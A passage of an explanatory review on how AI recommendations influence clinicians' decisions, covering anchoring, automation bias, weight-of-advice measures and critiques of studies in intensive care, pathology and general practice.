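# How AI recommendations change doctors' decisions: anchoring, automation bias and the role of second opinions

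## What happens when a doctor is shown an AI recommendation?

Medical AI systems can propose a diagnosis, risk score, drug dose or whole course of treatment, but a clinician usually makes the final decision. Researchers in psychology, computing and medicine study how far clinicians move towards the AI's proposal, whether this improves their decisions, and how often clinicians who were right on their own end up wrong after seeing it. Their two main terms are anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring, a term from the psychology of judgement, is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a value one has already seen. Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

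A doctor in intensive care must decide how much fluid a patient with sepsis should get over the next hour. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects up to 50 million people worldwide, and about a fifth of them die. Doctors support the failing circulation with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the blood, and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that far too much or far too little of either can kill. Nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, so the doctor cannot look it up.

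*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six simulated patients. They worked one at a time in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physician carried out an examination, chose hourly rates for fluid and noradrenaline, and rated their own confidence. A screen then showed the AI's doses with explanations, and the physician answered the same questions again. Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 trials (46%).

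The research team, not an AI, wrote those doses, some reasonable and some dangerous. They told the physicians beforehand that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. One dangerous dose was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The AI Clinician, which recommends sepsis treatment, is a real system of this type. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined its hazards in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, as a step to take before any hospital deploys it.

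A changed dose is not necessarily a mistake. Some of the physicians may have noticed something when they reconsidered, or reasonably given weight to a system with a good record. Others may have moved towards a number because it was in front of them, or adopted it without looking back at the chart. The count of 105 includes all of these cases, and the terms anchoring and automation bias are attempts to distinguish them.

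### Anchoring

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65, even though the starting number was irrelevant to the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

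The number on the wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is an error. But a dose recommended by a competent AI system is evidence, and a doctor who ignored it altogether would lose useful information. Anchoring in the strict sense is therefore only the movement beyond what the advice justifies. Researchers can easily measure the total movement as the "weight of advice", which is the change from first to final judgement divided by the distance from the first judgement to the advice. This measure does not separate justified movement from anchoring.

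People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers, then adjusted too little from that result. A doctor's own first guess could keep a later judgement too close to it in the same way, which matters for the design of the medical experiments.

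### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in work on pilots and flight simulators. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early experiment from 1992 with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Three quarters of the pilots followed the recommendation, while a quarter of those using a traditional checklist made the same error. In 1998, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave the standard definition of the term as the errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut.

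The definition covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong machine advice, as when a physician accepts the steep vasopressor increase even though the monitor shows high blood pressure. In an omission error, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a tumour because the software did not mark that part of the image.

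In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used a laboratory simulation of flying to test how people respond when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They were told that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid missed six that needed a response and gave instructions that contradicted the instruments on six others.

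Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. There is no comparison group for the directives because students without the aid received none. The aid improved ordinary performance, so the students who made these errors still did better overall in the same session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it.

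The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they believed it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. The error rates should not be applied to hospitals, because the participants were undergraduates using a joystick for course credit, but the study's definitions have carried over much better.

### Where the two overlap

Anchoring occurs when a value that a person has seen, even a random one, pulls their judgement towards it, while automation bias occurs when a person relies on a machine and leaves checking undone. Each can occur without the other. The wheel of fortune produces anchoring, but nobody treats it as a decision aid or relies on it to do their checking. An omission error is automation bias without an anchor, because the machine displayed nothing for the judgement to move towards.

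Most of the medical experiments study commission errors, but different causes can lead to the same error. Suppose a doctor would give 200 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 350. She may have started from 500 and come down too little. She may have skipped the second look at the chart that would have kept her at 200. Or she may have thought that the system might know something and split the difference, which can be sensible. The chosen rate doesn't show which of these happened. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, makes the same objection to an experiment outside medicine in which people worked with AI predictions. The experimenters could observe only disagreement with the AI, so they could not tell whether a person was adjusting from an anchor or deferring unless there was a clear reason not to.

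Some researchers treat anchoring as part of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists by Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), does so on the grounds that when people work with computers, anchoring tends to take the form of fixating on the machine's advice, even when they have the expertise to assess the case themselves. Other researchers measure the two separately. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a radiology trial by Pesapane and colleagues reported rates of 32 in 180 for automation bias and 31 in 180 for anchoring bias when heatmaps accompanied the AI's recommendations. Such similar rates might mean that the two labels describe much the same behaviour, but they could also come from different cases.

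Automation bias and anchoring are worth distinguishing even where the data can't show which one occurred, because they call for different remedies. A reminder to check the chart would help a doctor who never looked at it, but not one who studied it carefully with the AI's recommendation already in mind.

Checking is more complicated than the 1998 definition suggests. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak automation bias, in which the user does not consult available evidence against the machine, from a strong one, in which the user knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The strong form looks more like deference than laziness. They also argue that automation bias requires contrary evidence, so someone who follows a wrong instruction when nothing within reach contradicts it has made an error but shows no bias. This requirement is hard to apply to sepsis. Because the best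 dose is unknown, the evidence against a recommendation is often a matter of degree, and only extreme doses, like the vasopressor increase for a patient with high blood pressure, give a clear case.

### Advice first or advice second

An experimenter can show the recommendation at two different moments, and the choice decides what the experiment can find out.

In an advice-first design, the clinician sees the recommendation along with the case and makes one decision. To detect an influence, researchers must compare people who get advice with people who don't, or people who get good advice with people who get bad advice. The wheel-of-fortune and simulated-flight experiments worked this way. Such a comparison gives the average effect on a group but cannot show what any one doctor would have done alone, and doctors differ a great deal. Nagendran and colleagues analysed 19 of the physicians from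 the simulated ward and found that, before they saw any advice, their fluid doses differed from the mean dose for the same patient by an average of 217 ml an hour. A doctor who sees a recommendation of 500 ml an hour and prescribes that dose may have followed the advice, or may have been going to prescribe it anyway.

An advice-second design removes that doubt by having the clinician commit to a judgement before seeing the recommendation. The simulated ward study used this order, which was necessary for counting the 105 changed prescriptions. Researchers also need a written first judgement to count negative consultations, the most worrying event in this field, in which a clinician replaces a correct first judgement with a wrong one after receiving wrong advice.

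Asking doctors for a dose before showing them the recommendation could make its influence look smaller or larger than it is. A doctor who has just named a dose in front of a researcher may stick to it more firmly than one who has only been considering the case. If a person's own starting value can act as an anchor, as it did for the students doing multiplication, the first dose may weaken the effect of the AI's, and the experiment may understate the influence of advice in ordinary use. It could also overstate that influence, because people sometimes change their answers simply because they are asked twice. All 228 trials included a recommendation, so Festor and colleagues could not measure how many doses would have changed without one.

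Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches without help, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. After two weeks few people will remember what they wrote about a particular patch, so the first answer has less influence on the second. But a pathologist's estimates may also change over two weeks for reasons unrelated to AI.

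Software on real wards can show its recommendation before or after the doctor makes a decision. A program that displays its dose as soon as the doctor opens the patient's chart is advice-first, so the hospital will have no record of what its doctors would have prescribed on their own.

### The clinician as the safety check

Nagendran and colleagues expect that most AI in high-stakes settings will, at least in the near term, support human decisions rather than replace them. Rosbach and colleagues say this holds in medicine because errors can do serious harm and the law has not settled who is liable when a machine causes one. The professional therefore stays responsible. This arrangement assumes that a clinician who would recognise a bad dose when working alone will also recognise it when a machine has recommended it.

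In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid missed 3% of the six critical events, while students with an aid that failed to flag those events missed 41%. An engineer who tested people on their own, then assumed they would catch what the aid missed, would have underestimated their misses by a factor of more than thirteen.

Doctors may well be better safeguards against bad AI advice than undergraduates, and there is recent evidence that they filter out a good deal of it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical-care physicians imperfect AI advice on six difficult sepsis decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. They still missed the optimal treatment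 in more than four decisions out of ten, though they might have made some of those mistakes without AI advice.

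## How strongly does a recommendation influence the decision, and how much influence is rational?

A doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 200. She has covered half the distance between her own dose and the machine's, so her weight of advice is 0.5:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

If the machine had recommended 1,100 ml and she had again settled on 200, the weight would be 0.1. The patient would get the same dose in both cases, but the doctor would have given the second recommendation much less credit. A low weight can still produce a large change. If the machine had recommended 3,100 ml, a weight of 0.1 would have taken her to 400 ml, four times her first choice.

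The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first judgement, because the denominator is then zero. Scores fall below 0 when people move away from the advice and above 1 when they go past it. When the advice is close to the first judgement, even small changes can produce extreme scores. A doctor who goes from 290 ml to 280 ml after advice of 300 ml scores −1, which looks like a strong reaction against the machine, although she changed the dose by only 10 ml. Researchers commonly replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which stops a few extreme answers from dominating the mean but also hides any reaction against the advice.

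Rosbach and colleagues, in their study of pathologists, used a normalised version that always lies between 0 and 1. They took the distance from the first judgement to the final one, and divided it by that same distance plus the distance from the final judgement to the advice. For a first dose of 100 ml and advice of 300 ml, the two measures compare like this:

| Final dose (ml an hour) | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
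|---|---|---|
| 80 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 340 | 1.20 | 0.86 |

The normalised version ignores the direction of the change, so a doctor who cuts her dose to 80 ml after advice of 300 ml gets a small positive score. Also, if the AI agrees exactly with the first judgement and the doctor then changes her answer for some unrelated reason, her final judgement is equally far from her first judgement and the advice, and the score is exactly 0.5. Random variation in a person's answers therefore tends to push the average towards 0.5, the same value as a genuine compromise.

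A third approach uses regression, which avoids dividing by the gap. Researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the final judgement from the first judgement and the advice, and read the two coefficients as weights. The choice of method affects the result. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting outside medicine, the regression weight on a personal AI's recommendation was 0.55, while the mean weight of advice was 0.41. For a human expert, the two figures were 0.55 and 0.44. A difference of 0.1 between two studies that used different measures may therefore be due only to the measures.

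### How much weight does the advice deserve?

None of these measures shows whether a doctor moved too far. Judging that requires a benchmark, and forecasters developed one long before medical AI because they often have to combine two predictions of the same quantity. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the weights that minimize the error of the combined forecast.

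Suppose that a correct dose exists, even though nobody knows it. The doctor's judgements miss it by errors that average zero over many patients and have a standard deviation of D, which measures their typical size. The machine's errors also average zero and have a standard deviation of M. The correlation r measures how far the two tend to err in the same direction on the same patients. If the doctor puts a weight of w on the advice and 1 − w on her own judgement, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is:

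(1 − w)²D² + w²M² + 2w(1 − w)rDM

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

w = (D² − rDM) ÷ (D² + M² − 2rDM)

Suppose a doctor's errors have a standard deviation of 100 ml and a machine's have a standard deviation of 50 ml. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the best weight for the machine's judgement is 10,000 ÷ 12,500, or 0.8. The errors of the combined judgement then have a standard deviation of about 45 ml, lower than either alone. Although the doctor is much less accurate, her judgement still deserves a fifth of the weight because her errors sometimes cancel the machine's.

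If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 7,500 ÷ 7,500, or 1.0. She should adopt the machine's dose, because her own judgement adds nothing to it. Correlated errors are likely when doctor and machine work from the same chart, or when the machine has learned from the decisions of doctors like her. At higher correlations the formula gives a weight above 1, so it isn't necessarily irrational for her final dose to be further from her own estimate than the machine's dose is.

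If doctor and machine are equally accurate, the best weight on the machine's recommendation is 0.5, as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1. This is why psychologists often treat 0.5 as the standard for advice from a peer, but it isn't a standard for advice in general. If the two standard deviations in the example are swapped, so that the machine is less accurate than the doctor, the best weight with independent errors drops to 0.2.

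A doctor can shift towards an AI's advice without being biased. If she moves halfway, she has moved too little if the AI is twice as accurate as she is, about the right amount if they are equally accurate, and too far if it is half as accurate. To call her shift anchoring in the strict sense, a researcher would need to know the size of the doctor's errors, the size of the AI's errors, and how the two are correlated. Most medical experiments don't measure all three.

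The formula also rests on assumptions that *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) sets out: neither source errs systematically in one direction, the harm of an error grows with its square, and the weights add up to one. The first two may not hold in medicine. If a machine regularly under-doses one type of patient, the remedy is to correct its doses for those patients, because averaging would only partly fix the problem. Squared error also treats 200 ml too much and 200 ml too little as equally harmful, which may be false for a patient with a failing heart. *Forecast combinations* notes that the best weights depend strongly on how lopsided the harms are.

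Doctors don't know the three quantities either, and a wrong guess adds error. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), an uncertain weight adds variance equal to the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the gap between the two judgements. In the example with independent errors, a doctor who aims for a weight of 0.8 but typically misses by 0.2 adds 500 to a variance of 2,000. Her standard deviation rises to 50 ml, the same as if she had copied the machine. The paper uses this to explain why forecasters who estimate the best weights so often do worse than those who take a plain average. I wouldn't expect a doctor with a few minutes per patient to do better than the forecasters.

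Averaging makes sense for doses, but a doctor can't settle halfway between two diagnoses. For right-or-wrong decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) sets out a different benchmark. The doctor's final accuracy depends on how accurate she and the AI are separately, how often she accepts correct advice when she was wrong, and how often she accepts wrong advice when she was right. Suppose she is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If she accepts 60% of the advice that would correct her and 30% of the advice that would mislead her, she will be right 80.2% of the time, barely more often than if she always followed the AI. If she accepted only 10% of the misleading advice, she would be right 83% of the time.

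This example separates how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this distinction to measure reliance, comparing people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but in the best-chosen cases. A doctor who follows the AI as often as she should can still do badly if she follows it for the wrong patients.

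### General practitioners and a cancer risk calculator

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) 20 written cases of patients with possible symptoms of colorectal cancer. For each case, the GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have the cancer and gave a range they were almost certain contained the answer. They then saw the case again with an estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator derived from the records of 2.5 million patients. Everyone had to type in a second set of answers, even if they wanted to keep the first, so that nobody would keep an estimate just to avoid the effort of changing it.

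The GPs' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the GPs then moved 10.2 points towards it. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, which Pálfi and colleagues call one of the highest values in the literature. To calculate it, the researchers excluded the 7% of answers in which the GP had already agreed with the calculator and capped another 3% that fell outside the range.

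However, few answers had a weight near 0.54. The GPs ignored the calculator completely in 29% of answers and adopted its figure exactly in 27%. In only 12% did they give it a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, roughly averaging its figure with their own.

Whether a doctor averages the two estimates or chooses between them affects her accuracy. In the earlier example, the doctor's and machine's errors were independent, with standard deviations of 100 and 50 ml. If she always moves halfway to the machine's recommendation, her final errors have a standard deviation of 56 ml. If she adopts half of the recommendations at random and ignores the rest, her mean weight is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 79 ml. Choosing is more accurate than averaging only if she has some ability to tell when the machine is right.

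Pálfi and colleagues think a weight of 0.54 was too low, and that the best weight for this calculator was probably close to 1. The cases contained little beyond the facts that QCancer uses, so the GPs had almost no information of their own to add. That argument seems right for the experiment, but it doesn't apply directly to a GP's surgery, where the doctor can examine the patient, ask further questions and may have known the patient for years. The patients in the experiment were also invented, so the researchers had no cancer outcomes and used the calculator's estimate as the standard.

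The further the calculator's estimate was from a GP's own, the more points the GP moved, and this increase slowed only slightly with distance. The GPs therefore did little to discount recommendations far from their own view, although doing so would protect patients from the worst machine errors. GPs who gave a narrower range around their first estimate moved less. Telling half of the GPs how the calculator worked and how accurate it was made no detectable difference.

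GPs often changed their risk estimate without changing their decision. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) reported in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* that, in the same experiment, GPs' inclination to refer the patient changed 26% of the time and their decision switched entirely only 3% of the time.

The weight clinicians give to advice also depends on where they think it comes from. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative-care clinicians to estimate the chance that each of five patients would survive another two weeks. Everyone received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told a random half that it came from another clinician. The mean weight was 0.44 among those told the advice came from an algorithm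 and 0.31 among those told it came from a clinician.

Identical advice is equally accurate under either label, so the two groups can't both have given it the best weight. The difference needn't reflect a prejudice in favour of machines, because Bruun and colleagues told the algorithm group that the tool had proved as accurate as a doctor or nurse and gave the other group no such assurance. Anyone who believed that statement should have moved about halfway towards the advice, and the algorithm group's weight of 0.44 is close to that.

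Outside this clinical work, people give better advisers only moderately more weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. In the worked example, the best weight rose from 0.2 for an adviser half as accurate as the person receiving the advice to 0.8 for one twice as accurate.

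### Intensive-care doctors and the AI Clinician

Before the simulated-ward experiment, some of the same researchers had used an on-screen experiment to measure how AI doses influenced doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive-care doctors and gave each 16 sepsis cases, the first four for practice. The cases came from the records of real patients in Boston, and the doctors chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour.

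Each doctor worked under four conditions, on different patients. In one they saw only the patient's data. In another they also saw a graph of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients. In the remaining two they saw the AI Clinician's doses, either alone or with the five features that had contributed most to its classification of the patient.

Compared with the prescriptions of doctors who saw the same patients without any added information, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml an hour when doctors saw the AI's dose, 85 ml when the AI's dose came with an explanation and 70 ml when they saw peer doses. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute, respectively. The differences from baseline were significant in both AI conditions but not in the peer condition, and the explanation had no detectable additional effect.

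These are absolute differences, in which 50 ml more and 50 ml less both count as 50, so chance variation between groups of doctors adds up instead of cancelling out. Even two groups looking at identical screens would have shown a gap. In the peer condition, for example, the 70 ml difference was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. On this evidence, the AI did influence the amount of fluid, but probably by less than 90 ml an hour.

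Nagendran and colleagues conclude that AI suggestions influenced doctors more than peer doses did. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one condition and a non-significant result in another don't establish a difference between the two. The formats also differed, since the AI gave a single number while the peer information was a spread of past doses. The study didn't collect a first judgement from each doctor before showing the advice, so the 90 ml can't be converted into a weight of advice.

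Nagendran and colleagues asked doctors four questions about their attitudes to AI beforehand, and found no significant link between the answers and how close the doctors' doses came to the AI's. Years of experience made no difference for fluid doses and had a very faint link for vasopressor doses (a correlation of −0.09). The researchers discount that link, and it could easily be due to chance because they ran many tests without correcting for the number. When asked afterwards how likely they were to use such a system, trainees averaged 2.55 out of 5 and senior doctors 2.16. A hospital whose staff seem lukewarm about AI in a survey shouldn't assume that the software won't affect their prescriptions.

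Showing everyone a recommendation didn't always make doctors' prescriptions more alike. Doses varied less from doctor to doctor when the recommended or peer dose was lower than what doctors gave on their own, and more when it was higher. Perhaps some doctors followed an increase while others held back. The difference may also arise because doses can't go below zero, which leaves low doses less room to vary.

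### Were the pathologists anchored?

Rosbach and colleagues recorded participants' initial judgements, which the 2023 experiment did not. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the tumour percentages alone and then again with AI two weeks later. The predictions came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the image patches and made substantial errors on the rest. Half of the readings in each round had a ten-second countdown.

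The participants' average error fell in the second round, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. In a regression on all 560 second-round estimates, the coefficient was 0.55 for the person's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's prediction. Rosbach and colleagues interpret the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect, partly because it exceeds the roughly 30% by which people typically move towards advice.

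But 30% describes what people usually do, which isn't necessarily what they should do. The AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Since the AI was closer more often than the participant, giving its advice a weight of a little under one half doesn't look excessive.

A more basic problem with the 0.44 is that nobody read the patches a second time without AI, so the experiment doesn't show what second readings would have been without it. An accurate prediction would correlate with the second reading even if the pathologist had never seen the prediction, because both track the truth.

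A regression can give an AI's prediction a large coefficient even when the AI has no influence on the doctor. Suppose, as a made-up example, that true tumour percentages vary between patches with a standard deviation of 25 points. A pathologist reads each patch twice, and an AI, whose output she never sees, reads it once. All three readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. A regression of her second reading on her first and on the AI's prediction gives the AI a coefficient of 0.42, because the AI's prediction provides extra evidence about the tumour and so helps predict her second reading.

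Real pathologists probably repeat some of their mistakes, since a patch that misled them once may mislead them again. If half the variance in a pathologist's errors recurs on the second reading, the AI's coefficient drops to 0.21 and the coefficient on her own first reading rises to 0.71. How much of the observed 0.44 reflects the AI's influence therefore depends on how consistent a pathologist's readings are. A group that read the patches twice without AI would have shown this.

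The findings on time pressure have the same weakness. With the countdown, the AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the coefficient for the person's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The countdown also made unaided readings less accurate, and a less accurate first reading predicts the second one less well, which can raise the AI's coefficient even if the AI has no more influence. Hurried people may well still rely more on the AI. When Rosbach and colleagues split the data by quality, the AI's coefficient was 0.74 where its prediction was closer to the truth than the first estimate and 0.30 where it was further away. Some of that difference would also appear without any influence, for the same reason.

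The drop in average error is good evidence that the AI had an effect, unless two weeks and some practice had made the participants better at the task. But the study doesn't establish anchoring in the strict sense. The experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues provides the missing comparison, though for a different task, because its physicians also made some decisions without AI. They chose the AI's recommended sepsis treatment in 26.8% of decisions when they saw the recommendation and in 8.0% when they didn't, so the advice accounts for only part of the 26.8%.

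Rosbach and colleagues also found that reliance on the AI, on the normalised measure, fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of professional experience, a difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced. However, only two participants had less than five years of experience, while 15 had more than 15. Reliance was slightly lower when participants were more confident in their unaided reading. It was higher when they were more confident in their aided reading, by 0.08 per point on a five-point scale. This last result may mean that confident people rely more on the AI, or that people feel confident because their answer matches the AI's.

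### Counting negative consultations

Averages like these don't show how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. To count such cases, Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They used 25% because one form of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had already published the counts from the same experiment in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. In 38 of the 560 readings with AI, a participant switched from a correct assessment to a wrong one after a wrong prediction (a negative consultation). In 29, a participant switched from a wrong assessment to a correct one after a correct prediction (a positive consultation). The automation bias rate of 7% that both papers report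 is the share of readings with a negative consultation. It was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 readings each.

Average error fell even though more decisions changed for the worse than for the better, because average error measures distance from the truth, while the count of changes includes only estimates that crossed the threshold. A pathologist who moves from 60% to 75% when the truth is 80% has reduced her error by 15 points without crossing the threshold. Another who moves from 26% to 24% when the truth is 27% has added only two points of error, but she has crossed the threshold, so this counts as a negative consultation. An AI can therefore improve most estimates and still do net harm near the threshold, where the estimate decides whether a sample is fit for the test. The 38 cases were not all near misses, however, since their final estimates were wrong by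 23.6 points on average.

The 7% is a share of all 560 readings, so it doesn't measure how likely a pathologist is to follow a wrong prediction. The 560 include cases in which the participant and the AI already agreed, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance from those. They also include every case in which the participant's first estimate was wrong. A negative consultation can happen only when the first estimate is right and the AI is wrong, and neither paper reports how many such cases there were. Participants followed the AI in 19% of them if there were 200, and in 38% if there were 100.

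The same problem affects a more reassuring claim by Rosbach and colleagues, that participants were reluctant to accept predictions that contradicted their first judgement. They base this on participants accepting such predictions in only 67 of 560 readings, which shows reluctance only if many more than 67 of the predictions contradicted the participant's first judgement.

Rates of negative consultation over all decisions are also hard to compare between studies, because they depend on how often the AI errs. Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% fits the range of 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, and take this as a sign that automation bias is much the same across medicine. But the doctor in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time and accepts 30% of the advice that would mislead her, has a negative consultation in 4.2% of decisions if the AI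 is wrong a fifth of the time. If the AI is wrong half of the time, the rate rises to 10.5%, even though she is just as likely as before to accept misleading advice.

The AI may not have caused some of the 38 negative consultations. A pathologist might estimate 26% for a patch one week and 23% two weeks later, crossing the threshold without any advice. In some readings, the AI agreed with a correct first estimate and the participant still crossed to the wrong side. The frequency of those crossings would give a rough idea of how many of the 38 negative and 29 positive consultations would have happened without advice.

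## By what mechanisms does a recommendation change the decision?

A man arrives at an emergency department with a slight cough and sudden chest pain. When the doctor opens his chest X-ray, software has already drawn a box around a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and labelled it "pneumonia, 80%". The haze is a shadow from overlapping blood vessels. The man has a small pneumothorax, air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, at the top of his left lung. Disease at the top of the lung is easy to overlook, as Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) note in *Do as AI say*, a study of advice on chest X-rays.

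The doctor records pneumonia. If she had spotted the pneumothorax before seeing the label, this would be a negative consultation, but that wouldn't explain why she changed her mind. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ in what she would have looked at, what would have come to mind and what might have prevented the error. More than one could be true of the same doctor.

### Stopping the correction too early

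Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and don't move far enough away from it. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps. A person considers a value, moves further from the anchor if it doesn't seem good enough, and repeats this until satisfied. Since a wide range of values usually seems good enough, people tend to stop at the edge of the range nearest the anchor.

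Suppose that, given the X-ray and the man's history, the doctor would accept any probability of pneumonia between 20% and 60%. She starts from the software's 80% and looks at the X-ray just long enough to test each figure. She rejects 80% and then 70%, and writes down 60%, believing that she has corrected the software. If she had started from her own guess of 5%, she would have stopped at 20%.

On this account, a doctor with more time and more reason to be accurate should end up further from the anchor. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) found that people stopped at the first plausible value unless they were able and willing to search for a better one. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists two later attempts to repeat these experiments, one that failed and one with mixed results. In the failed attempt, warning people about the anchor didn't make them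 adjust further. In the other, people were again anchored, but neither warnings nor mental load changed how strongly.

It is also unclear whether people adjust in this way from a number someone else gives them. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich had people nod or shake their heads while answering, to make them readier to accept or reject the values they considered. Nodding kept answers closer to the anchor, but only when people had produced the anchor themselves. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and work down. Doctors don't produce an AI's figure themselves, so this evidence applies better to the first guess they record in an advice-second experiment.

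Simmons and colleagues don't think the two types of anchor differ so fundamentally. They argue that people also adjust from numbers given to them, but that researchers struggle to detect this when people are unsure whether to adjust up or down. A doctor who sees 80% beside a nearly clear X-ray knows her estimate should be lower. If the label is 40%, she may not know which way to adjust, and trying harder could move her estimate in either direction. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move steadily in one direction from an anchor.

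People may also stop adjusting because a large correction feels extreme. In an experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants adjusted less if they had first considered whether the answer lay within a smaller distance of the anchor rather than a larger one. The doctor might stop at 60% because a 20-point cut already seems large, even if 30% looks just as plausible to her.

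### Finding the evidence that fits

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*, proposed that an anchor affects which facts come to mind. *Anchoring effect*, a review of the competing theories by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes the steps. To compare the true value with the anchor, people first test whether the two might be equal by searching memory for facts that fit. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when they make their own estimate.

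The doctor in the example asks herself whether this could be pneumonia. She studies the patch at the base of the lung and remembers the man's cough and a patient last week whose pneumonia looked much the same. She doesn't think of the sudden start of the pain, which points to a pneumothorax. Her report describes the patch in detail and mentions the cough but leaves out the tops of the lungs, even though she may have worked hard on the case.

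Mussweiler and Strack tested the memory step by asking people whether the average price of a German car was higher or lower than a given figure, either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, and then timing how quickly they recognised words on a screen. Those who had considered the higher price recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster, while those who had considered the lower price recognised words such as "VW" faster.

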